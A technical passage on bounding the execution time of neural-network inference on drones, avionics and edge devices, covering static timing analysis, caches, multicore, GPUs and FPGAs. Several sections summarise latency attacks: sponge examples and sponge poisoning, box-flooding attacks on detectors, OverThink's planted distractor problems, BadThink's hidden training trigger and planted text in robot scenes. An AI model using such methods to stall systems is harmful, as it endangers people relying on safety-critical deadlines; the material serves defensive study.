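The execution time of an inference model depends on the program P, the target platform H, the state s in which the program starts, and the input x. The starting state includes which data are already in the processor's cache (a small, fast memory) and anything the program has kept from earlier inputs. The worst-case execution time is

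WCET(P, H) = the largest execution time over all permitted s and x

*Computation of WCET using Program Slicing and Real-Time Model-Checking* (2011) takes the maximum execution time over inputs only. The starting state also matters, because the time a modern processor takes to execute a single instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude with the processor's state (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem*, 2008).

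No method can compute the WCET of every program, because it would also have to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Real-time developers avoid this problem by limiting how often each loop can repeat, which is easy for a feed-forward network, where data pass through each layer once. But nobody can try every input and starting state, so the true WCET usually stays unknown, and engineers work with other numbers. For the drone's avoidance network, they might be:

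| Quantity | Example | How it relates to the true WCET |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time measured in 10,000 runs | 46 ms | Never above it, often below |
| True WCET | 58 ms, but nobody knows this | |
| Proved upper bound | 70 ms | Never below it, usually above |
| Longest response time, using the proved bound | 92 ms | Adds waiting and interruption |

Wilhelm and colleagues reported in 2008 that most of industry relied on measuring execution times, which they considered unsafe where a late result is unacceptable. Engineers often add a margin of 20 percent to the longest measured time, but here that would give 55 ms, which is still too low.

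### The property to prove

The response time runs from the arrival of the input to the delivery of the result. Let C be a proved bound on the WCET, W the longest the program can wait before it starts, and I the most time it can lose to interruptions and competition from other programs. With a deadline D, the property is

C + W + I ≤ D

For the drone, the total is 70 + 10 + 12 = 92 ms, which is within the 100 ms deadline. If the program that saves video can use the memory without a time limit, I has no upper bound, and the developer can't prove the property no matter how fast the network runs on its own.

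*How to Compute Worst-Case Execution Time by Optimization Modulo Theory* (Henry, Asavoae and colleagues, 2014) explains that in a control loop that repeats at fixed intervals, the computation has to finish before the next interval begins. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) gives the example of a small racing car whose controller must produce an output every 100 ms. The researchers could guarantee that the controller would finish within 82.83 ms, which leaves about 17 ms for waiting and interruption.

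One late run refutes the property. A bound above the deadline, however, doesn't show whether the program can really be late or the bound is just loose, as *On Systematic Testing for Execution-Time Analysis* (2015) points out. If the drone's bound were 90 ms instead of 70, for example, the total would be 112 ms, although the true maximum is only 58 + 22 = 80 ms. Similarly, when a robustness verifier returns "unknown", its user can't tell whether the property fails or the verifier just couldn't prove it.

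### Why timing belongs to the program on the device

Two models with the same outputs can take different amounts of time to run. If a developer adds 1,000 ReLUs to the small network and multiplies their outputs by zero, y stays the same for every input, but the program takes much longer unless the compiler removes the useless work. Conversely, changing y = h1 - h2 to y = h2 - h1 reverses the alarm without changing how long the program takes.

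Execution time depends on the platform as much as on the program. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of an object detector, describes an "export gap" between a model's speed on a training GPU and its speed on the final device. Earlier detectors in the YOLO family use an operation called softmax to calculate the positions of objects. Softmax takes negligible time on a server GPU, but it is often the main cause of delay on the integer-only chips in phones and drones.

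A timing bound still holds after retraining if the new program runs the same instructions with different numbers and the bound didn't depend on the old numbers. The developer has to check this, because a compiler can remove any multiplication by a constant 0 or 1. The small network's weights are all 1 or -1, so its program needs no multiplications. Retraining could change the weights to values such as 0.97, and the program would then need six multiplications.

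### The argument that a network's time is constant

A feed-forward network's equations contain the same multiplications and additions for every input. If each operation takes a fixed time, the total is constant, and one measurement gives the worst-case execution time (WCET).

*Serving DNNs like Clockwork* (2020), which presents a system for running networks in data centres, similarly argues that inference is a deterministic sequence of operations with a predictable execution time on a GPU. But Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, report non-negligible variation in the inference time of driving networks. They analyse how the data, I/O, model, runtime software, hardware and the rest of the perception system affect it.

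These findings are compatible. In Clockwork, a single process controls each GPU, and the system runs a request only if it predicts that the request will finish within the time limit. A car's computer, by contrast, may have to run many programs at once. The constant-time argument holds only if the program carries out every operation in the equations, each operation always takes the same time, nothing else slows the processor down, and the program does nothing but run the network.

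A programmer might write a ReLU as the branch "if z is above 0, keep it; otherwise use 0". The processor predicts which case will apply and loses time when the prediction is wrong. If each wrong prediction adds 15 clock cycles, 300 ReLUs can add 4,500 cycles, or 4.5 microseconds at 1 GHz. Developers can avoid this delay by using an instruction that computes the maximum of two numbers without a branch.

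Standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic uses a special format for nonzero numbers smaller than about 10⁻³⁸, and some processors take many times longer to handle them. Developers can set the processor to replace these numbers with zero, or switch to fixed-point arithmetic. The guarantee of 82.83 ms for the racing car depended on fixed-point arithmetic. With floating-point arithmetic, the researchers could not guarantee the 100 ms deadline because execution times were too hard to predict.

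**Caches.** One of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks has about 13,000 parameters, which take up 52 kilobytes. Suppose the processor needs 1 nanosecond for each multiplication and 100 nanoseconds to fetch 64 bytes from main memory. If the parameters are already in the cache, the network takes about 0.013 ms. If another program's data has replaced them, fetching them adds 0.081 ms, so the same calculation takes about seven times as long.

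Starting every test with an empty cache doesn't guarantee the worst case either. Wilhelm and colleagues report that on the Motorola ColdFire 5307 processor, finding an instruction in the cache could make the whole program slower. The processor could then fetch further instructions based on a wrong prediction, displacing useful data from the cache. A cache miss would have prevented those fetches and delayed the program less.

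Special hardware can remove much of this uncertainty. *Work-in-Progress* (2024) presents a processor and compiler for neural networks that schedule every access to external memory in advance. It contrasts this design with GPUs, which engineers optimise for average speed.

Programs on other cores can delay a network through shared memory without changing its output. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) found in a controlled experiment on a single platform that stable outputs and reliable timing were separate properties. It proposes measuring both before medical software goes on sale. Reserving memory time for each program limits the delay but may slow the other programs.

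Many processors lower their clock speed when they get hot, so a calculation that takes 40 ms at 1 GHz can take 80 ms at 500 MHz. Developers can fix the clock speed or calculate the execution-time bound for the lowest speed the processor may use.

### Networks that skip work

ReLUs output many zeros, and some chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. On those chips, execution time depends on how many zeros an input produces. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that uniform images can leave fewer zeros to skip, so a camera facing a blank wall might slow the network down without any attacker.

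In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a network use as much time or energy as possible. They reported increases of about 30 times for language models but much smaller ones for image networks. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a later study measured at most about 3 percent more energy on image classifiers and could not reproduce the original results. It adds that ordinary GPU programs generally don't skip zeros.

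An attacker who can tamper with training can make a network produce fewer zeros on every input. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) found that this could remove almost all the benefit of chips that skip calculations with zeros. In its simulations, energy use rose by up to 57 percent, while accuracy changed by at most 3 percentage points. A timing bound that assumes there are no zeros to skip holds for tampered networks, sponge examples and images of blank walls.

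Early-exit networks save time by stopping as soon as an intermediate layer is confident enough. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) showed that small changes to images could remove 90 to 100 percent of this saving. In one test, the first layers ran on a small device and the rest in the cloud. The changes raised average latency from 0.5 to about 11 ms on one image dataset and from 7.4 to about 11 ms on another, or about 22 and 1.5 times as long. The paper's summary gives 1.5 to 5 times, but Gu and colleagues explain that this figure compares the delay with the 2 ms the attacker spends on each image.

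A developer can still prove a time bound for a model with early exits if the bound includes every layer and every confidence check. The exits save energy on average, but the developer can't count on them to meet a deadline.

### Object detectors

Many object detectors propose thousands of overlapping boxes and then remove duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. This step compares boxes in pairs, so 101 boxes need up to 5,050 comparisons and 19,000 boxes need up to 180 million. *Overload* (2023) explains that researchers had paid little attention to how long this step takes because they mostly tested clean images on high-end GPUs, where the time is negligible. According to *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), processing time stays constant up to a certain threshold, then grows with the square of the number of boxes.

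Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, altered images so that a detector proposed many false boxes but still found the original objects. A test that checked only for missed objects would not reveal the delay. In a later attack that Gu and colleagues describe, the number of boxes rose from 101 to about 19,000 and the total time from 15.2 to 41.4 ms, but the detector found only 18 percent of the original objects. Under a weaker version of the attack, the detector still found 64 percent of them and took 24.0 ms, within the 30 ms limit the researchers had chosen.

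Such attacks may be less practical than these figures suggest. Monteuuis and colleagues, in an evaluation reviewed by Gu and colleagues, tested four of the attacks and found that they did not carry over to other versions or sizes of the same detector. They also timed the filtering step for different numbers of boxes. YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 boxes to this step and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. On a GPU, neither number exceeded time limits of 100 to 500 ms. On a CPU, YOLOv5 could take 2 seconds, while YOLOv8 stayed below 500 ms. Capping the number of boxes therefore limits the filtering time, although this limit was measured and not proved.

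Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10 and YOLO26, don't need the filtering step. In one experiment, altered images changed the running time of such detectors by no more than 1 percent but slowed the tracking program that runs after them. With small alterations, the whole system took at most 1.47 times as long and met every 33 ms deadline with one widely used tracker. With alterations four times as large, the system took up to 13.54 times as long with another tracker and missed every deadline.

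A tracker's execution time also depends on its starting state, because it stores objects from earlier frames. In another experiment, false objects raised the average number of stored tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and the tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 ms. Tests that restart the tracker before each image would miss this delay.

### Language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs its network again for each one. Even if every run took the same time, the total would depend on the length of the answer. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) cites experiments in which a translation system's running time was directly proportional to the length of its output.

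This explains most of the slowdown that Shumailov and colleagues measured in language models. In their most dramatic result, the response time of a commercial translation service rose from 1 ms to 6 seconds. In later experiments on three public translation systems, changing a single character or token increased the time by 85 to 3,153 percent. Delays could be this long because developers had set generous output limits. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

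Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes their timing even less predictable. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they may produce long, repetitive reasoning even for 2 + 3, without any attack. Researchers have also lengthened the reasoning deliberately:

- *OverThink* (2025) added distracting problems to documents that a model would read. On one set of questions, the number of reasoning tokens rose by up to 46 times, while the model still gave the expected answers.
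- *BadThink* (2025) tampered with a model's training. A normal response took 5 to 10 seconds, but a hidden trigger extended this to 3 to 5 minutes without making the answer wrong.
- *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) placed text in scenes shown to three models that interpret images for robots. Specially selected text raised the average response time to between 2.23 and 2.72 times its normal value, while random text made almost no difference.

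A developer can bound the execution time by stopping the model after a fixed number of tokens. If reading the longest permitted prompt takes at most 0.5 seconds and generating each token takes at most 30 ms, a limit of 500 tokens gives a bound of 15.5 seconds. The 30 ms has to cover the slowest token, which is often one of the last because the model has more text to process by then. Instructing the model to be brief doesn't give a bound, because the output may still be long.

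### Which variations a developer can remove

Developers can remove or limit all of these variations, but usually at some cost.

| Cause of variation | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Branches in activation code | Use instructions without branches | Little or none |
| Very small numbers | Replace them with zero or use fixed-point arithmetic | Slightly different outputs |
| Caches | Schedule memory accesses in advance | Needs suitable hardware |
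| Shared memory | Reserve memory time for each program | Other programs may run more slowly |
| Clock changes | Fix the clock or assume its lowest speed | A slower program or a higher bound |
| Skipped zeros | Assume there are none | A higher bound |
| Early exits | Include every layer in the bound | A higher bound |
| Box filtering | Limit the boxes that enter the filter, or use a detector without one | A limit may discard real objects |
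| Output length | Stop after a fixed number of tokens | Some answers remain unfinished |

### From a slower step to a missed deadline

A large slowdown in one step may have little effect on the whole system. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for steps that run one after another. If a step normally takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes A times slower, the total becomes

1 + f × (A - 1)

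times as long. If the drone's system normally takes 40 ms and has a deadline of 100 ms, it can tolerate a total slowdown of 2.5 times. A step that takes 10 percent of the normal time would have to become more than 16 times slower to cause a missed deadline. For a step that takes half the time, more than 4 times would be enough.

An attack that slows a program down gives only a lower limit on its WCET, because another input might take longer. But the attack can refute a claimed bound, much as a counterexample refutes a claim of robustness. Gu and colleagues warn that a WCET derived only from ordinary inputs is unsafe if an attacker can influence how much work the program does.

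Some defences reduce the slowdown but set no upper limit on it. Special training in *Can't Slow me Down* raised the speed of a detector under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second, but a different attack might still slow it down. *OverThink* found common filters for malicious inputs largely ineffective, and in another study 98.4 to 99.8 percent of the attacks got past the filters.

A fixed limit on the amount of work is more dependable because it doesn't require recognising an attack. The limit has to apply before the slow step. One common YOLO setting limits the number of objects the detector reports, but the program applies it after the filter has compared the boxes. The setting therefore protects the tracker from too many new objects in each frame, but it doesn't shorten the filtering.

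Limiting the number of objects and tracks that a tracker compares can greatly reduce tracking time. In the experiment with 1,677.7 stored tracks, such limits cut it from 139.90 to 12.62 ms. Further measures, such as deleting tracks that were probably false, reduced it to 6.27 ms and cut the share of missed 50 ms deadlines from 100 to 0.7 percent. They did not restore tracking accuracy. Limits can also affect normal operation. On one detector, a limit strict enough to remove almost all of the slowdown let through only 42 percent of the detections in unaltered images.

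Each limit covers only the step it protects. When researchers tried the same defence on a tracker that also compares the appearance of objects, tracking took 10.94 seconds under attack, including 10.85 seconds spent comparing appearances before the limits applied. To prove that the system meets its deadline, the developer needs a time bound for every step between the sensor and the result.

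## How a bound on execution time is obtained

A developer can bound the execution time of a step by static timing analysis, which examines the program without running it, or by running the program many times and reasoning from the measurements. Wilhelm and colleagues accept only static analysis as a guarantee, because measurements can miss the worst case.

Suppose, for illustration, that the arithmetic in the small network takes 40 clock cycles, and each ReLU takes 5 cycles if its input is positive and 3 otherwise. A developer tests only inputs where x2 > x1 > 0. In every test x1 + x2 is positive and x1 - x2 is negative, so every run takes 40 + 5 + 3 = 48 cycles. But at (1, 0.5) both ReLU inputs are positive, so the run takes 40 + 5 + 5 = 50 cycles.

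More varied tests would soon find this, because 75 percent of the ODD takes 50 cycles. Measuring code coverage would not have helped. If both ReLUs share one piece of code, the tests that gave 48 cycles have already run both of its branches.

### Paths and loops

Static analysis usually starts from the binary, the machine code that runs on the device, because the source code doesn't show which registers the compiler uses or where data sit in memory, and both affect timing. The analysis tool decodes the binary and divides it into basic blocks, stretches of instructions without branches. It then builds a control-flow graph, which records which blocks can follow one another. For the small network, the graph has one block for the arithmetic (a simplification) and two alternative blocks for each ReLU.

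Some jumps are hard to decode because the program computes their destination as it runs. Software that reads a network from a file and looks up a function for each layer may contain many such jumps. A program written for a single network can call its layers directly, which makes the control-flow graph much easier to recover.

Next, the tool has to find the maximum number of times each loop can run. It computes a range of possible values for every register and variable at every point in the program, much like the interval bounds that verifiers use for local robustness. If a loop counter starts at 0, rises by 1 on each pass and stops at 50, the loop runs 50 times. A layer that connects 50 inputs to 50 neurons has two such loops, one inside the other, so it performs 2,500 multiplications. When the tool can't find a maximum, the developer has to supply one. If that number is too low, the final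 bound on execution time will be too low.

The ranges can also rule out paths. Suppose the ODD of the small network contained only inputs with x1 between 0.1 and 0.4 and x2 between 0.5 and 1. Then x1 - x2 would lie between -0.9 and -0.1, so the second ReLU could never take 5 cycles and the bound would fall to 48.

If the ODD instead contained every input with x1 above 0, x2 above x1 and x2 at most 1, the true maximum would still be 48 cycles. But the tool would report 50 if it kept a separate range for each input, because both ranges would run from 0 to 1 and allow x1 - x2 to be positive. To get 48, it has to track the relation between the two inputs. Bound-T, one of the tools that Wilhelm and colleagues surveyed, describes instructions with linear equations and inequalities, which can express such relations. With either ODD, the bound of 48 holds only while the inputs stay in the ODD, so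 a faulty sensor could still cause a run of 50 cycles.

### Caches and pipelines

In the example, the block times of 3, 5 and 40 cycles were given. On a real processor, the time for a basic block depends on what ran before it, so the tool has to find a limit that holds however the program reaches the block. It does this by abstract interpretation, which means running the program on descriptions that each cover many possible states.

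For a cache, the description can be a list of data that are certain to be in it. Suppose one branch of a program reads A and B, the other reads A and C, and the cache has room for all three. Where the branches meet again, only A is on the list. The tool can then treat the next read of A as a certain hit, but it must allow for a miss when B or C is read. B may well be in the cache, but leaving it off the list makes the analysis less precise without making it unsound.

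How much the tool can put on the list depends on which data the cache discards when it is full. A cache that discards the least recently used data is the easiest to analyse. Many processors use simpler rules, and Wilhelm and colleagues report that these make the cache's contents less predictable.

On processors like the ColdFire chip in the previous section, a cache hit can make the whole program slower than a miss, so it isn't safe to assume a miss when a tool cannot determine which will occur. An instruction that finishes early in the pipeline may cause a similar slowdown by letting another instruction occupy a unit that a more urgent one needs. Tools for these processors have to follow both possibilities, so the number of states can become very large.

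The bound is also less precise if the tool assumes that every pass through a loop takes the same time. Wilhelm and colleagues describe a loop that runs 100 times, with one slow pass and 99 that take half as long. If the tool uses the slow time for all 100, the bound is almost twice the true value. This pattern is common because the first pass often has to load the instructions into the cache. A tool can avoid this imprecision by analysing the first pass separately.

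The bound relies on a model of the processor. Wilhelm and colleagues warned in 2008 that manufacturers generally didn't disclose enough to build such a model and safely check it. Toolmakers can compare their tool's predictions with measured times, but like any testing, this can't show that the model is free of errors.

### The costliest path

The tool now has a time for each block and limits on how often the loops run. In the last step, it looks for the path with the largest total time. It can do this without listing the paths by using one variable for the number of times each block runs, then applying integer linear programming to find the whole numbers that give the largest total.

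For the small network, let a be the count for the arithmetic. Let p1 and n1 be the counts for the two branches of the first ReLU (positive and not positive), and p2 and n2 those for the second. The solver maximises

40a + 5p1 + 3n1 + 5p2 + 3n2

with a = 1, p1 + n1 = 1 and p2 + n2 = 1. The maximum is 50, with p1 = p2 = 1. If the range analysis has shown that x1 - x2 is never positive, the tool adds p2 = 0 and the maximum becomes 48.

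Loops need one more kind of constraint, a limit on how many times they run. In an example from Wilhelm and colleagues, the test at the start of a loop takes 3 cycles and runs at most 100 times. The longest path through one complete pass, including the test, takes 31 cycles. The last test only ends the loop, so there are at most 99 complete passes and the bound is 99 × 31 + 3 = 3,072 cycles.

The solver has to find the true maximum. If it stopped early and returned the slowest path found so far, a slower one might exist, and the result would not be a safe bound.

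For neural networks, this search is much easier than an exact proof of robustness. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 paths, and a robustness verifier may have to work out which of them are possible. The timing tool can instead assume that every ReLU takes 5 cycles. The bound is safe even if no input makes all 300 positive, and with these timings it is at most 600 cycles too high.

### Code generators for neural networks

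Developers can make the analysis easier by generating simple code. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) presents a code generator for aviation and other safety-critical uses. It turns a trained feed-forward network into C code whose WCET the OTAWA tool can bound. The researchers compared it with the generators Keras2c and uTVM. *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* (De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues, 2023) lists the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the image classifiers LeNet and AlexNet, and the audio network AudioNet as test cases.

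The generated program runs the layers one after another and stores the results in fixed-size arrays. Early versions were slow on convolutional layers. Rewriting these layers as matrix multiplications halved the measured time on average. A further version, which suits the processor's cache sizes and uses vector instructions that process several numbers at once, cut it by 98 percent on average.

*A predictable SIMD library for GEMM routines* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2024) improves both the speed of matrix multiplication and the predictability of its memory accesses, although faster code often has less predictable accesses. It derives formulas for the largest number of cache misses in a matrix multiplication. The target processor's first-level data cache has 256 sets, each with room for two blocks of 64 bytes. A block's address determines its set, and consecutive blocks go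 to consecutive sets.

One of their rules is to pad each row of a matrix to an odd number of blocks. Suppose a row's 256 four-byte numbers fill exactly 16 blocks. Each row then starts 16 sets after the previous one, so a column uses only 256 / 16 = 16 of the cache's 256 sets, which together hold 32 blocks. If the program reads down 256 rows, most of the column's blocks have left the cache by the time it starts the next column. With one block of padding, each row has 17 blocks. Because 17 and 256 have no common factor, the column's 256 blocks fall in 256 different sets and all fit in the cache together.

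For the routines that copy and rearrange the matrices, the formulas overestimate the cache misses by at most 0.03 percent. For the main multiplication routine, the overestimate averages 5 percent and reaches 13 percent for one configuration with small blocks. The rules slow the program by less than 5 percent on average. The formulas don't yet give a time bound, because the processor also has a second-level cache that discards data at random. Modelling that cache is left to future work, and the full timing analysis to a separate tool.

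### How far the bounds are from measured times

Few published results include both a bound and a measurement for the same processor. In *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues report both for NSNet2, a network with about 3 million parameters that removes background noise from speech. Their generator, NeuralCasting, produces C code for Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis.

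| Network | Analysis tool | Bound | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSNet2 on Patmos | Platin | 64.4 million cycles | 28.6 million cycles |
| GoogLeNet-type image classifier, one core | OTAWA | 29.0 billion cycles | 2.42 billion cycles on a different processor |
| The same classifier, four cores | OTAWA | 26.8 billion cycles | 2.22 billion cycles on a different processor |

The figures for the image classifier come from Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*. OTAWA had no model of the processor they measured, so they ran the analysis for a different ARM chip. They say that the bounds and measurements are therefore not comparable, so the figures do not show that the bounds are 12 times too high.

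For NSNet2, the bound is 2.25 times the measured time. Nearly all of this gap probably comes from the data cache. Platin could not determine the address of any of the 1.74 million data accesses it counted, so it could not guarantee any cache hits. It added 21 cycles for each access, or 36.5 million cycles in total. The rest of the bound is 27.8 million cycles, close to the measured 28.6 million. A tool that could determine the addresses might therefore produce a bound much closer to the measured time. This should be possible in principle, because a network's weights stay at fixed places in memory and the program reads them in a fixed order.

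The choice of arithmetic made a bigger difference than the analysis. With floating-point scaling factors, the network took 12.1 billion cycles in an emulator. That is over 400 times as many as the final version, which uses fixed-point numbers and looks up its activation functions in tables.

Cerioli and colleagues say that the program meets its deadline but don't state the deadline. At 80 MHz, the bound is 0.80 seconds and the measured time is 0.36 seconds. The network processes sound in short overlapping frames. At 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech, frames of the size they describe would arrive about every 16 milliseconds. If the measured function handles one frame, as its inputs suggest, this prototype is more than 20 times too slow for live sound at that rate. The study is still good evidence that a tool can bound the execution time of a network this large.

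### Bounds built from measurements

Developers without a model of their processor must rely on measurements, but they can still use the program's structure. In this hybrid approach, they measure each basic block, take its longest observed time, and combine these times using the same path search as a static tool.

On the small network, this compensates for the faulty tests from the beginning of the section. If both ReLUs share one piece of code, those tests measure 40 cycles for the arithmetic, 5 for the positive branch and 3 for the other. The path search adds the arithmetic and two positive branches to get 50 cycles, although no test took that long. This result is safe only if the tests measured the longest time for every block, and on a processor with a cache, they may not have.

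Measuring execution time can also change it. The simplest method adds instructions that record the time, and those instructions take time to run. Wilhelm and colleagues mention hardware that avoids this problem by tracing the program from outside.

Measurements are also a useful check on a static bound, since a single run above it proves that the analysis is wrong.

### Extreme value theory

Probabilistic timing analysis uses measurements to estimate a time that a run exceeds with only a tiny probability, such as one in a billion, rather than a time that no run can exceed. Confirming such a low probability by direct testing isn't practical. To be 95 percent confident, developers would need about 3 billion runs with none exceeding the estimated time, which would take almost five years at 50 ms per run.

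Extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate the height of rare floods, extrapolates from fewer measurements. One version divides the measurements into groups and looks only at the longest time in each. If the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, the maxima of large groups usually follow one of a small family of curves. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the probability that the longest time in a group is at most t is

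exp(-exp(-(t - m) / s))

where m sets the position of the curve and s its spread.

Suppose the drone's developer divides 10,000 runs into 100 groups of 100 and finds that m = 43 ms and s = 0.6 ms fit the maxima well. A group of 100 runs exceeds a high value of t about 100 times as often as a single run does. The time that a single run exceeds with probability p is therefore about

m + s × ln(1 / (100p))

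For one run in a billion, the estimate is 43 + 0.6 × 16.1 = 52.7 ms. The true WCET in the drone example was 58 ms, so some runs could take longer than the estimate. The estimate might still be acceptable if the one-in-a-billion probability is right.

That depends on how quickly the curve falls beyond the measurements. The general formula has a third number, the shape, which is 0 for the Gumbel distribution. Changing the shape to 0.1, with the same m and s, raises the estimate from 52.7 to 67.1 ms. A hundred maxima are generally too few to tell a shape of 0 from one of 0.1, so the estimate depends heavily on a number the developer can't measure well.

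Independence is also doubtful on ordinary hardware. Each run starts with the cache contents left by the previous one, and a series of runs can heat the processor until it lowers its clock speed. Some versions of the theory allow for some dependence. Statistical tests can detect strong dependence, but passing a test doesn't prove that the runs are independent.

The most serious objection is that the tests may leave out the conditions that cause the longest times. Suppose a particular cache state makes the drone's network take 58 ms and occurs once in 100,000 runs. A set of 10,000 test runs has a 90 percent chance of missing it. If they do miss it, the curve would fit the measurements well and give a probability of one in a billion for exceeding 52.7 ms, when the real probability is 10,000 times higher.

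Supporters of probabilistic analysis have responded by proposing processors that place or replace data in the cache at random. The timing then no longer depends on where the compiler put the data, and repeated runs sample many layouts. Critics reply that tests can still miss a rare, slow layout, and that randomness removes guaranteed cache hits that a static tool could have used. Random placement also does not make the test inputs representative.

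Both sides can cite real unpredictability in execution times. When Aït-Aïssa and colleagues measured their classifier ten times, one layer took about 500,000 cycles in nine runs and 1.02 million in the other. Ten measurements are far too few to fit a curve, and a developer would first need to know what caused the slow run. The theory is most convincing when engineers can explain why the times vary and have made sure the tests cover every cause. Without that knowledge, an estimate of one in a billion depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

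### Multicore processors

Several cores can share the work of one network, which shortens the computation but adds transfers between the cores. Suppose the small network's 40 cycles of arithmetic consist of 15 for each of the two sums and 10 for the final subtraction. Two cores can compute h1 and h2 in parallel in at most 15 + 5 = 20 cycles. One core then sends its result to the other, which does the subtraction. If the transfer takes 8 cycles, the bound is 20 + 8 + 10 = 38, compared with 50 on a single core. If the transfer takes 25 cycles, the bound rises to 55, and a single core would be better.

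Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended ACETONE to automatically assign each layer to a core and fix the order of the layers on each core before the program runs. No layer interrupts another. A core that needs a result from another core waits for a flag in shared memory to change, then copies the data. To find the time bound, the researchers add up the times on each core between these waiting points and take the slowest core's total for each interval.

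Finding the best schedule is NP-complete. For random graphs with 50 layers, an exact solver took at least 54 minutes on average and often reached its one-hour limit. A faster method, which may repeat a layer on several cores to avoid a transfer, took at most about two minutes per graph, but its schedules were sometimes worse. An hour of solving is acceptable because the developer computes the schedule only once, before deployment.

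Using four cores instead of one lowered the bound for the GoogLeNet-type classifier by only 8 percent, because two early convolutional layers account for 83 percent of the single-core bound and the generator can't divide a layer among cores. In the later part of the network, which has parallel branches, the bound fell by 46 percent and the measured time by 31 percent. The researchers attribute the smaller drop in measured time to cores waiting for one another before they write.

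The measured total also fell by 8 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the times of the individual layers, which together fell by about 90 million cycles out of 2.42 billion, or less than 4 percent.

The greater difficulty is interference between cores over memory and shared caches. In the same experiment, all four cores loaded the input at once, and this step took 3.4 times as many cycles as on one core. Cycle counts for most other layers barely changed. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues do not analyse interference but add a margin for it to every computed time, so the four-core bound is safe only if that margin is large enough.

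If NSNet2 ran on one core of a four-core processor whose cores take turns using memory, each of its memory accesses could have to wait for one access from each of the other three cores. At 21 cycles per access, that is a wait of up to 63 cycles for each of 1.74 million accesses, so a safe margin would be roughly 110 million cycles. Adding it would raise the bound from 64 to 174 million cycles, even if the other cores were usually idle.

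System designers can reduce this penalty in several ways:

- Divide the shared cache so that programs on one core can't remove another core's data.
- Give each core a fixed share of memory accesses in each short period, and pause any core that has used up its share.
- Reserve periods for memory transfers. A core loads the data for a layer into its own memory, computes without using the shared memory, then writes back the result.

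Reserved periods suit neural networks because the developer knows before the program starts which weights each layer will need. The layer's data must fit in the core's own memory, so the developer has to split a large layer into pieces, each with its own loading period. The developer can then bound the computation time as if the core were running alone, and bound the transfer time from the fixed timetable. Isolation of this kind also makes it possible to examine programs separately under AMC 20-193.

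### Graphics processors

A GPU runs thousands of threads, small pieces of a calculation, in groups. A hardware scheduler assigns these groups to processing units as the units become free. Manufacturers generally don't publish the scheduler's exact rules, and without them nobody can build a reliable model for static analysis. The processing units also share caches and memory. In many small devices, the GPU shares its main memory with the CPU, so a program that runs only on the CPU can still slow the GPU down.

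The arithmetic causes less trouble, and the Clockwork system relies on networks having predictable execution times when a single process controls the GPU. Justifying a bound therefore depends on either running the network alone on the GPU or knowing the longest delay that other work can cause.

Suppose the drone's network runs on a GPU, and its developer has accepted a bound of 70 ms for the network alone. A second network on the same GPU takes up to 30 ms and can't be interrupted, so the drone's network might have to wait that long before it starts. With 12 ms for other interference, the total is 70 + 30 + 12 = 112 ms, which exceeds the 100 ms deadline. If the developer splits the second network into pieces of at most 10 ms and lets the drone's network run as soon as the current piece finishes, the total falls to 92 ms. Some data-centre GPUs can also divide their processing units and memory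 among programs, which removes most of the competition but leaves each program with less computing power.

None of this produces the 70 ms figure, which for a commercial GPU normally comes from measurements and a safety margin, or from extreme value theory. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues chose to speed up small and medium networks on ordinary cores because, they say, the aviation industry is still moving from single-core to multicore processors and isn't yet ready to use dedicated accelerators.

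### Field-programmable gate arrays

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the developer can configure. The developer can build a circuit for one network instead of writing a program for a fixed processor. The circuit's design then determines its timing. For example, a circuit can compute both possible results of a ReLU and select the right one, so positive and negative inputs take the same time.

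For example, an ACAS Xu network performs about 13,000 multiplications per input. If a circuit has 50 multipliers and each can start one multiplication per cycle, the multiplications take 260 cycles. If passing results between layers takes another 140 cycles, the total is 400 cycles, or 4 microseconds at 100 MHz, for every input. The developer can confirm the cycle count by simulating the circuit, and no cache or operating system can change it.

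Timing is no longer this simple when the weights don't fit on the chip, because the circuit has to fetch them from external memory, which must regularly pause to refresh its contents and may also serve other devices. The memory can also become the slowest part. If a network has 3 million weights of one byte each and the memory delivers 1 gigabyte per second, fetching them takes 3 ms however many multipliers there are. The circuit can fetch the weights for one layer while it computes the previous one. Each step then takes as long as the slower of the two, and the bound has to include the longest refresh delay.

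An FPGA can also hold a complete processor that has caches and runs programs as usual. Cerioli and colleagues ran the Patmos processor on an FPGA. The NSNet2 network needed more than the board's default 2 megabytes of memory, so they moved it to larger external memory chips. Running a network on an FPGA therefore doesn't make its timing constant, and the developer of a processor like Patmos still needs a timing tool.

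### Recurrent networks and transformers

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues assume a fully connected or convolutional network, in which every loop has a fixed length. NSNet2 is recurrent, so it passes some results from each frame to the next. This doesn't complicate the timing much, because the program handles one frame at a time and the stored results always have the same size.

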